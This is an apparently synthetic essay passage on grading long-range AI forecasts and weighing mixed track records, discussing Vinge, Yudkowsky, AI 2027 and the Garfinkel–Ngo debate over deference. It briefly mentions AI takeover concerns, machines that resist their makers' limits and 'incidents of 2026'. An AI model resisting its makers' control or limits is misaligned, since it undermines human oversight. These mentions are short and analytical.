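The sceptic is ahead, having given the present situation about five times the probability that Vinge did. That lead is evidence for the sceptic, because Vinge's forecast implied that the event would probably have happened by now, but it is provisional. The score will swing by 6.5 bits in Vinge's favour if the event comes in 2029, whereas the sceptic will gain only another 1.9 bits if it has not come by the end of 2030.

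Anyone who gives a range of dates will fall behind such a sceptic before the event, because every uneventful year in the range lowers his score. His deficit is largest just before he turns out to be right. If the event comes in 2029, a grader who stopped scoring at the end of 2028 would have recorded Vinge as three bits behind, at most a year before he took a lead of more than four bits. Anyone grading a forecast early should therefore report the current score and how far each remaining outcome could move it.

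The 5% and 90% are the scorer's assumptions, and the published result should state them. If "surprised" meant only a 15% chance on each side of the range, the sceptic would now lead by 1.9 bits. Vinge would lead by 3.8 bits after an arrival in 2029, and the sceptic by 2.7 if there were no arrival by the end of 2030. Spreading the probability evenly over the range is also doubtful, because Vinge expected the software to take a while after the hardware arrived. If his probability rose steadily from 2005 to 2030, the sceptic would now lead by 1.7 bits, and Vinge would lead by 5.1 after an arrival in 2029. All three assumptions give the same leader in each case, so a scorer can be much surer of who is ahead than of the margin.

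### Baselines, bundles and graders

The sceptic in this example was invented with hindsight. A fair score compares the forecast with a baseline from the same time, because a forecaster can score well by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people from that time or a straight extrapolation of the trend as it then stood.

Tetlock's forecasts were easier to score because each of his questions had a complete set of possible answers. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question had three answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. A chimpanzee throwing darts would in effect give each answer a probability of one third. The experts, who had twelve years' experience on average, barely beat the chimpanzee and lost to simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent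 past. Collins thinks the formulas are the fairer baseline. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though people who quote the book seldom mention this.

The nearest thing to a baseline for Vinge's forecast is the 1972 survey of computer scientists. By 1993 the respondents who had said "within 20 years" were already wrong. If we treat the shares of the remaining two answers as probabilities, the chance of a date after 2022 is 57% (42 ÷ 74), and the chance of a date after 2026 is perhaps 55%. Vinge now scores about 1.5 bits worse than this baseline, and the sceptic about 0.8 bits better. The comparison is rough because the survey was two decades old when Vinge wrote and was about machines equal to people, not superior to them.

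Forecasts that depend on the same assumption, as many of Drexler's did, need to be scored together. Suppose a writer makes ten forecasts at 90% each, all of which will come true if engineers build a molecular assembler and fail if they don't. If no assembler appears, adding up the ten logarithmic scores gives a penalty of 33 bits. But the writer effectively made one forecast at 90%, for which the penalty is 3.3 bits. Successes need the same correction. A scorer can grade the shared assumption once, then grade only what each forecast added to it.

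Some forecasts are conditional. Armstrong and colleagues separate predictions of dates from *scenarios*, which say what will follow if something happens, and from *plans*, which say that a certain method will work if somebody tries it. Hanson's claim that cheap, easily copied human-level machines would cause mass unemployment is a scenario. Nobody has built such machines, so the claim can't be scored yet, and his beliefs about when they will arrive should not affect its score.

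An early forecast of machine intelligence often includes a date, a route to get there and a consequence, and each should be scored separately because an average would hide the differences between them. Moravec did very well at predicting when hardware would become cheap, but badly at predicting the order in which machines would gain their abilities. His view that robots would displace people remains untested.

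Listing many routes to an outcome can also inflate a forecaster's total probability for it. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios, the total averaged 1.58. A forecaster who describes four ways to reach superhuman intelligence may likewise overestimate the probability of each. If the forecaster also gave an overall probability, the scorer should use that instead of adding the parts.

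Scoring will still involve some judgement, and having several people grade the same forecasts independently shows how much. The raw agreement rate can mislead because graders will sometimes agree by chance. If two graders each mark three-quarters of a list false, they will agree on 62.5% of the items by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). Actual agreement of 80% would then be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Removing the forecaster's name where possible also helps, since most graders will already have a view of someone like Kurzweil.

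### Lateness as pace

A forecast with many milestones can be scored more finely than right or wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month. In a February 2026 post for the AI Futures Project, updated in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

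If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, each remaining step would take about one and a half times as long as in the scenario. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028. According to one reader's summary, the project's revised range for fully automated coding is late 2027 to mid-2029. But the pace may well change. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will speed up AI research, so a slow start could delay later steps by more than this, while a sudden success in automating research could make up the lost time.

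A grader can measure pace by the share of the predicted change that happened by the forecast date, or by dividing the time the forecast allowed by the time the full change took. A 1972 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection had carbon dioxide in the air reaching 380 parts per million in 2000. The level was about 327 in 1972 and nearly 370 in 2000, so about 80% of the predicted rise had happened by then. It passed 380 around 2005, so the full rise took 33 years instead of 28, which is a pace of 85%. The two results can differ much more for something that grows exponentially, as many AI measures do, so a grader has to say which method he used.

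The 65% is an average over measures that behaved very differently. One of the worst was "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI developers. One of the scenario's authors explained in the comments that their starting estimate had been too high. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, they thought uplift had only reached the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. The forecast was therefore wrong about both the level of uplift at the time of writing and its rate of growth. Grading the two separately would show this, whereas a single percentage for uplift makes it look as if there had been no progress.

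Readers raised other problems that the numbers don't show. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders found a gap of at most two months between the top American companies. The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean retraining every day or week and gave the claim a B or B minus. Kokotajlo resolved the ambiguity by pointing to the rest of the scenario, which describes constant learning only in early 2027, so nobody should expect it in 2025.

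The next grading will be harder because the same result could be on schedule by one model and far behind by another. The original model behind the scenario implied that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. A newer model by the same group, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, implies tasks of about a working year, roughly 17 times as long.

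Until an event happens, we can only put an upper limit on its pace, and that limit falls as time passes. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years of March 1993. Almost 34 years have passed, so the pace is at most 89% of what he predicted, and it could be zero if the event never happens. A pace score should therefore accompany the verdict on the original deadline, not replace it.

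### Excuses after a miss

Tetlock recorded how his experts defended themselves when events went against them, and LeCompte's review of his book, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defences. Experts said that the conditions for their forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. Others said that the future was hopelessly unpredictable, that they had made the right mistake given what was at stake, or that they had been unlucky.

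The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea, relied on these defences most. Foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and doubt all of them, were better forecasters. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for the hedgehogs' objections, giving credit for near misses, difficult questions and bold predictions that came true. The gap between the groups closed only when he gave implausibly large credit for near misses.

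Some of these defences can still be valid. A forecaster may say that his conditions were not met if he stated them beforehand, but he may not add conditions afterwards. Vinge stated his when he limited his forecast to a future without catastrophe. Bostrom's explanation of the word "case" is acceptable mainly because the word was already in his abstract.

Scorers can give credit for near misses if they give it to everyone. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts often defended their own forecasts as nearly right, but almost none of them said that a rival who had predicted something that failed to happen should get the same allowance. Suppose one person says that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 and another says it won't. The first can claim to have been nearly right if it arrives in early 2031, and so can the second if it arrives in late 2029. A scorer who accepts one claim has to accept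 the other. The ranked probability score automatically gives credit for both kinds of near miss.

"Off on timing" is a good defence of a claim that something is possible, or that one thing will come before another, but not of a forecast that only gave a date. A forecaster who gave later years a reasonable probability doesn't need the defence, because he already gets credit for that in his score. The defence is weakest when the new date is open-ended. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said that long-run trends would eventually prove them right. Collins notes that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so at most a few of them could be right about where history was heading.

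People who warn of disasters that don't happen often say they made the right mistake. That can justify what they did, but it can't improve their score. If a loss would cost $10 million and has a 20% chance of happening, it is worth paying $1 million to prevent it, so the person recommending the precaution doesn't need to claim that the loss is likely. If the loss doesn't happen, a forecast of 20% lowers his score only slightly, while a forecast of 90% made to get people's attention should lower it more.

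Bad luck is a fair explanation for one missed forecast at 90% confidence, since one in ten such forecasts should fail, but it soon becomes a poor explanation as misses accumulate. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% will miss four or more only about 1% of the time.

A further test is whether the forecaster changes his mind. Bayes' theorem determines how far a surprise should move someone who has put probabilities on competing views. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%, while some hedgehogs became more confident. In the example of Vinge and the sceptic, someone who originally gave the two views equal weight should now give Vinge's about 16%. A typical fox would have come down from 50% to 30%, and a typical hedgehog to 44%.

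### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

All of these methods need good forecasts, and very few exist for periods longer than ten years. Muehlhauser found several studies that had checked large collections of long-range forecasts, but most of the forecasts were vague, had no stated confidence, or had no baseline for comparison. Some were precise but impossible to check. For example, a 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but neither of the two sources that might have settled it had a figure for that year. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had ever checked how accurate their forecasts were.

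Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study from researchers who had published a large review in 2013. That review had found that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but he found its model of a random guess unconvincing. The new study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to odd verdicts on other kinds of forecasts. He advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

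Tetlock's data are better but mostly concern shorter periods. His experts answered questions about periods of up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his book. He usually used "long-term" to mean three to five years. He later wrote that accuracy had declined towards chance five years out, and people often quote this as proof that long-range forecasting is impossible. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller drop than he had expected.

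The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run, asked mainly about events one to six months away. Just over a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. The best participants, known as superforecasters, did substantially better than chance and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but these results extend only about a year ahead, far short of thirty years.

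In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for some of the forecasts that had run for up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowledge of a subject can therefore help with forecasts up to 25 years ahead, at least on some questions. Those questions had fixed answers and concerned events that had happened before, so the experts could start from how often such events happen. Vinge and the others were forecasting something that had never happened, and most of them did not say precisely what it was.

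## How much trust a mixed record earns

Few readers will ever score a forecast, but most have to decide whom to believe, and they go partly by what a person has got right before. Deferring to someone means moving one's own probability towards theirs because of who they are, apart from the arguments they give. This is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything. Deferring to the early writers on AI is difficult because several of them saw that machine intelligence would matter when hardly anyone else did, but were then badly wrong about how or when it would come.

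### Garfinkel's case

The longest argument about how far to trust a mixed record concerns Yudkowsky. In April 2022 he published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the essay was frightening newcomers more than the arguments justified. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* he advised them to give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on AI risk. Garfinkel put the chance of an AI-caused existential disaster this century at a few per cent, which he still called extremely high.

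Garfinkel gave six examples. Two were forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI that had plainly failed. Three were positions Yudkowsky still held. In 2008 he had expected a small team with little computing power to produce a sudden leap. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, relying on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps. In 2016 he based an introduction to the subject on the economists' theorem about consistent preferences that Omohundro had also used. Critics such as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind later argued that the theorem implies very little about how real systems will behave. Last, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly allowed for his early failures when judging his later forecasts.

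Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had not asked anyone to defer to him. But people deferred anyway, and Garfinkel thought near-certainty would do harm if it was mistaken, because donors would neglect other dangers and outsiders would take the whole field for a cult.

He described his examples as cherry-picked and said a full survey would look better. That admission weakens the argument a good deal. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will have at least two failures 85% of the time, so a critic looking for two will usually find them. We can't tell whether two failures show a bias without knowing how many forecasts they came from.

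After a long discussion, Garfinkel posted an explanation of where the examples had come from. Years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history. They left him with the impression that at every stage of Yudkowsky's career, some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided his work. He meant the examples to be those beliefs. When he realized he could not prove that they were, and did not want to take the time to do a full count, he called them cherry-picked instead. He regretted leaving this background out.

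The claim he dropped was stronger than the one he published. Nobody builds a career on more than a few beliefs, so a critic could list nearly all of them and could not be accused of picking out only the failures. The nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build a seed AI both belong on that list.

Garfinkel also conceded that he had not supported his main conclusion. In his post, he gave two reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight: Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the arguments. Garfinkel then weighed the failures against these reasons without showing that the two sides balanced. He said he should have either defended that judgement properly or offered the examples only as evidence about reliability. He was also prepared to drop the example about consistent preferences, because two commenters had shown him a more favourable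 reading.

Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident forecasts, and that people should discuss such records in public. He also argued that being first with an idea does not make someone the best judge of it. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid escaped from a laboratory, for example, is not necessarily the most reliable judge of whether it did. Pioneers grow attached to their theories, and some are early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it. Garfinkel considered influence irrelevant too. If Yudkowsky had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, Garfinkel argued, Yudkowsky's estimates would deserve exactly as much trust as they do now.

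### Forecasts that Yudkowsky has disowned

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the exercise was unfair. The two clearest failures dated from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and Habryka compared quoting them to digging up school essays. At school, he had himself believed that any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode in any given year. Critics could quote Yudkowsky's early mistakes only because he had been honest enough to write them down. Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Habryka was sure he could compile a more damaging list about any leading figure in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible, where much of this argument took place.

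He also supplied a sentence that Garfinkel had left out. After forecasting a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, Yudkowsky's institute had added that "this is only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". That caveat makes the forecast a much weaker example of overconfidence. It does not excuse Yudkowsky's unhedged claim to Fehlinger on the mailing list that the Singularity would come before 2025.

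Garfinkel replied that a school essay usually repeats an opinion the pupil has picked up, whereas Yudkowsky had reached an unusual conclusion after long thought and founded an organization because of it. The conclusion also closely resembled his later one, since both times he was far more certain than other people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Another reader pointed out that disowning a forecast does not remove it from a person's record.

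Disowning a forecast should restore some trust if the forecaster has also changed how he forecasts. Habryka agreed that he would trust Yudkowsky less if Yudkowsky had blamed the old failures on bad luck. Garfinkel had looked for an account of what Yudkowsky learned from the nanotechnology episode and found none. Habryka pointed to a passage in the 2021 dialogue about Moravec. In it, Yudkowsky quotes what he said in 1999, when he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He admits that he was plainly wrong, but adds that hardly anyone in 1999 put probability distributions on such things.

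That is a poor excuse for Yudkowsky, because Hanson had been writing about bets on scientific questions since 1990 and belonged to the same mailing list, where members had discussed Vinge's odds for a Singularity in 1998. Yudkowsky now considers naming years harmful to clear thinking and has stopped doing it, though he has kept his near-certainty. Avoiding dates keeps him from repeating the mistake of 1999, but it also makes his predictions harder to grade.

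Habryka's objection deals fairly well with the two oldest examples, but it doesn't cover the 2008 debate, when Yudkowsky was 29. Yudkowsky has not disowned those views, and in 2022 Habryka, who still thought most of them were right, reasonably said that people can't be expected to apologize for beliefs they still hold. By the end of 2026, however, the evidence had gone against Yudkowsky's views on the need for computing power and on whether AI projects would learn from one another.

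### The price of original work

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, rejected the standard Garfinkel was applying. He said that opening up a new subject is nothing like forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that researchers with clean records mostly have them because they never made large claims. He also thought readers underestimate early work, because once an argument is familiar, they struggle to imagine how badly they would have done at inventing it themselves. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident and that readers should correct for this. But he thought deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and that most people in effective altruism should give Yudkowsky more weight for that purpose.

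He was also suspicious of people who look well calibrated. Some writers state the probability their own reasoning supports, while others first adjust it towards what everyone else thinks, which makes them look more sensible. Readers who defer to the second group are deferring to people who have already deferred to others, so fewer and fewer independent opinions remain.

The early forecasters support half of Ngo's claim. All of them were wrong about something important, and original thinkers may be unable to avoid such mistakes. But their confidence varied, and Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Legg all avoided certainty.

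Ngo also argued that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this counted for more than Garfinkel's whole list. That shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky's own writing had brought many of those people into the movement. Hinton and Bengio's agreement is stronger evidence, because they built the technology and came to fear it late in their careers. It supports the view that AI is dangerous, but not that extinction is nearly certain.

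Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated two questions, since Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker even if his probabilities don't deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the post's readers already took AI risk seriously. They disagreed about whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5% or 99%, and originality doesn't help settle that.

Shah added that Ngo's position suited researchers, who need ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. A donor choosing between work on AI and work on engineered plagues, for example, has to decide whose estimate of the risk from AI to use. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If that estimate is right, preventing extinction by plague will matter in only one future out of 10,000, because AI will kill everyone in the rest. If the chance is 50%, it will matter in half of them, so the choice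 of expert changes the value of the plague work 5,000-fold.

Ngo thought nobody should use Yudkowsky's figure in that way. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* he proposed treating each outlook as a member of a parliament, with votes according to how much one trusts it. A donor could then give each outlook a share of the budget to spend on whatever it ranks highest. Overconfidence does less damage this way, since someone 50% sure and someone 90% sure that nanotechnology will arrive within a decade would both recommend working on its safety. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to divide money. Somebody still has to set the shares, though, and cutting one outlook's share from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of the budget.

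One reader of Ngo's essay objected to treating a worldview as a single block. Most worldviews make strong predictions on only a few points, so a person can use each one for those points and look elsewhere for the rest. This approach suits Yudkowsky's record well. Someone could learn from him about machines that resist limits, where the incidents of 2026 partly support his view, without accepting what he says about how fast AI will improve.

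### A journalist changes his mind

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews retracts a criticism he made in 2015. He was then a journalist who associated effective altruism with malaria nets and hen welfare, and at one of the movement's conferences he found Bostrom, Soares and Musk on the main panel, discussing an AI takeover. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for the world's poorest people. He now considers it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He is no longer an outsider, since he works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

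Matthews blames two habits of thought. He assumed that if AI was about to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They were not, and he now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had believed. He also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI more than a decade ago "much, much more".

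He cautions that this kind of speculation often fails, citing the Extropians' 1995 estimates. The caveat is more damaging than he suggests, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler were all prominent Extropians. The failure he sets aside and the success he credits therefore came from overlapping groups who reasoned in much the same way.

Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who also writes about AI policy, made predictions about AI in 2025 that Matthews found very accurate, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews estimated it would reach $650 to $700 billion, or 25% to 35% more. These are good forecasts, but they cover only a year or two and mostly concern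 things that were already growing. Cotra's forecast for the following decades was much less accurate about the growth of effective compute. Her success with 2025 is a reason to take her predictions about 2027 seriously, but it is little evidence that she would be right about what a superintelligence would want.

Matthews's new trust has also changed his beliefs less than his language suggests. He is extremely sceptical of predictions of 30% annual economic growth and still doesn't think it is the most likely outcome, though in 2015 he would have dismissed such predictions without a hearing. He has adopted Ngo's kind of deference, which affects what he will consider more than what he concludes. One of his readers wanted to extend the same trust to people who say that AI systems may be conscious, but being right about the progress of a technology is very little evidence about whether AI systems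 are conscious.

### The technologies that did not arrive

People ask how much foresight the early AI writers had because AI arrived. Few ask the same about the nanotechnologists, although in the 1990s the two groups shared members, arguments and fears. The historian McCray (2012) groups the promoters of AI with those of space colonies, life extension and nanotechnology, as people who carried on an older faith in mechanical progress. If chemists had built a molecular assembler in 2013 and neural networks had remained a curiosity, people would now credit Drexler with foresight and think Vinge had bet on the wrong technology.

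A discussion under *Futurism's Track Record* shows how easily hindsight can make past writers look prescient. One reader complained that futurists had failed to predict home computers and the web. Another cited "A Logic Named Joe", a 1946 story by Murray Leinster that has networked home computers, something like a search engine and an AI that emerges by accident. A third said the pulp magazines had printed so many stories that a determined reader could find a match for almost any invention.

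The remedy is to look at everything a group predicted. The Extropians had successes besides AI. Tabarrok's *A double feature on the Extropians* lists three of them, Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, as the likely candidates for Bitcoin's unknown inventor. Tabarrok was also surprised by how much of today's argument about AI risk the members had already been through in 1996. But they also made forecasts in 1995 that failed. Luu partly avoided the bias by taking his futurists from an existing list, so he could not choose them for having been right about AI. But the list contained well-known futurists, some of whom may have become well known through a lucky success.

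A lucky success can even be a bad sign. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event is likely to be a poor forecaster overall. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Many of the correct predictions therefore come from people who go by intuition, rave about every new idea and constantly predict extreme outcomes. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the two researchers checked this against three years of experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal, and found that the experts who had succeeded by going against the consensus were the worst over the long term. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* also reports two laboratory experiments whose results fit the same pattern.

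Suppose that one new technology in twenty transforms the world. An enthusiast gives each of the twenty a 90% chance, and a more cautious forecaster gives each 5%. On the technology that succeeds, the enthusiast has a Brier score of 0.01 and the cautious forecaster has 0.90, where lower is better. Over all twenty, the enthusiast averages 0.77 and the cautious forecaster 0.05. Anyone who judges them only on the success will trust the less accurate forecaster.

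Among the early AI writers, this description fits Drexler and the young Yudkowsky, who were also confident about nanotechnology. It fits Legg badly because he kept to AI and gave a range. Denrell and Fang measured average accuracy over many forecasts, so a reader who wants one new idea may do better with the enthusiast, if he ignores the 90%.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how to weigh a success and a failure together. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that there is a 20% chance a forecaster has a good model of AI. With a good model, he is 80% likely to get the direction right, meaning that AI becomes enormously important within a few decades. Without one, he is 30% likely to. The route is hard for everybody to predict, so he is 60% likely to get it wrong with a good model and 90% likely without one.

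He turns out to be right about the direction and wrong about the route. The two possibilities are then

good model: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096,

no good model: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216,

and the chance that he has a good model is 0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.216), or about 31%. The direction alone would have raised it from 20% to 40%, and the route brings it part of the way back. This forecaster deserves more trust than someone with no record, though he still probably lacks a good model.

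How much trust a forecaster earns for getting the direction right depends heavily on how many contemporaries expected the same thing. If most did, even someone with no insight would probably have got it right by agreeing with them.

| Chance of the right direction without a good model | Trust after the direction | Trust after the route as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 57% |
| 30% | 40% | 31% |
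| 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 70% | 22% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |

Once that chance passes 53%, the mixed record leaves the forecaster with less trust than he started with.

The row that applies to the early writers depends on the claim. In the 1972 survey, 59% of the computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years, so that belief was common among people who knew the field. A sceptical reader of Matthews's essay added that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had shown dangerous thinking machines to huge audiences without help from the AI safety movement. Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore earn little trust for saying that such machines were possible and might be dangerous. They earn more for arguing that a machine with a harmless goal might resist its makers, which few people believed in 2000, and for treating the problem as worth a career.

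The 40% already accounts for our choosing a forecaster because he was right about AI, since people with good models are more common among those who were right. But the calculation goes wrong if some other success would have impressed us just as much. Suppose a writer promotes five technologies, each with the same 80% chance of arriving if he has a good model and 30% if he doesn't, and we remember him if at least one arrives. Without a good model, he has an 83% chance of being remembered (1 − 0.7⁵). With one, he is almost certain to be. His success is now very weak evidence of a good model, and after we account for his being wrong about the route, our trust falls to 17%. Even that is too high, because it ignores the technologies that never arrived.

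A confident mistake should reduce trust more than an ordinary one. A forecaster with a good model would know how uncertain the route was, so suppose he has only a 20% chance of being both confident and wrong about it, compared with 60% for a forecaster without a good model. A confident mistake then lowers the probability that the forecaster has a good model from 40% to 18%, whereas an ordinary mistake lowered it to 31%. This is roughly the difference between Yudkowsky, who was confident, and Bostrom, who was also wrong about the route but called his forecast about neuroscience a wild guess.

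### Questions, probabilities and plans

In the example, a good model is one thing, but a forecaster can be good at noticing neglected problems, bad at judging probabilities and useless at planning research. How much a record is worth depends on which of these skills the reader needs.

A mixed record like Yudkowsky's or Vinge's is worth a lot to someone choosing which questions to study. For that purpose, success means raising an important question when few others did, and wrong dates hardly matter. False alarms count against the forecaster, but each one wastes only the time needed to look into it. In a dispute under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a critic asked why anyone should care what Drexler thinks about AI after his forecasts of 1995. A defender gave the better argument, which was that he was recommending Drexler as a stimulus to thought, especially for his argument that advanced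 AI need not be a single agent with drives of its own, and that nobody had to defer to him. The critic replied that hundreds of other people write about AI and that singling one out is already a kind of trust. That is true, but this kind of trust takes little of a reader's time, since another reader reported getting through all of Drexler's recent essays in an afternoon.

Someone who needs a probability should look for a forecaster with many scored numerical forecasts. None of the early writers has enough of them, and a brilliant early insight doesn't make up for that. If five researchers put the chance of an AI disaster at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 99%, their average is 29%. Without the last researcher it is 11%, and if he counts double it is 41%. Ngo may be right that a twofold error rarely changes a decision to fund a particular project, but here the treatment of one confident person changes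 the answer nearly fourfold. Garfinkel suggested relying on the average view of able people who have studied the subject, but warned that those who choose to study AI risk may be the ones most inclined to believe in it.

Good scores on other subjects don't settle whom to trust about AI either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. Language models did significantly better than they expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were the furthest off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters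 get right and wrong*. Their records are a good reason to trust them about most things, but on AI they made the opposite mistake to Yudkowsky's in 2001. A sensible estimate would draw on both kinds of forecaster and leave a wide margin of error.

Being wrong about the route matters most when someone is choosing a technical research plan, because the work has to fit the machines that people build. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes important, a 20% chance that it does so by the expected route if it does, and a 50% chance that a method works on the machines it was designed for. A plan tied to that route succeeds 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5), while a plan that suits any route succeeds 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Yudkowsky was right in 2001 that AI would be important, but anyone who followed his plan would have worked on a programming language for a kind of AI that nobody has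 built.

Chris Olah, whom Matthews met at the 2015 conference, shared that belief about AI's importance but bet on neural networks. He more or less founded the study of what happens inside them, and researchers can use his methods on current models. When we judge a technical plan, this kind of evidence that someone understands real systems should count for more than how early they recognized AI's importance. Writers who were wrong about how AI would be built can still give good advice on questions that do not depend on it, such as whether competing companies will be able to stop.

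Even a correct view of how AI will develop does not guarantee a good plan. Ngo imagined a Kurzweil who rightly saw that computing power drives AI but had no useful advice to give, because he believed that individuals could not affect the future. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj's reply to Matthews, offers a real and more troubling case. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings to make AI safer, and it became essential to turning language models into products. Others who worried about AI showed how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer to train a single language model, while many colleagues doubted that it would work.

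Amodei was right about the direction of AI progress and the route it would take. Henryaj contrasts him with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep it secret until he believed Germany was working on a bomb. Henryaj admits that companies might have built the same models without help from people who feared them. If the companies needed that help, the most accurate forecasters of the 2010s helped create the danger they predicted.
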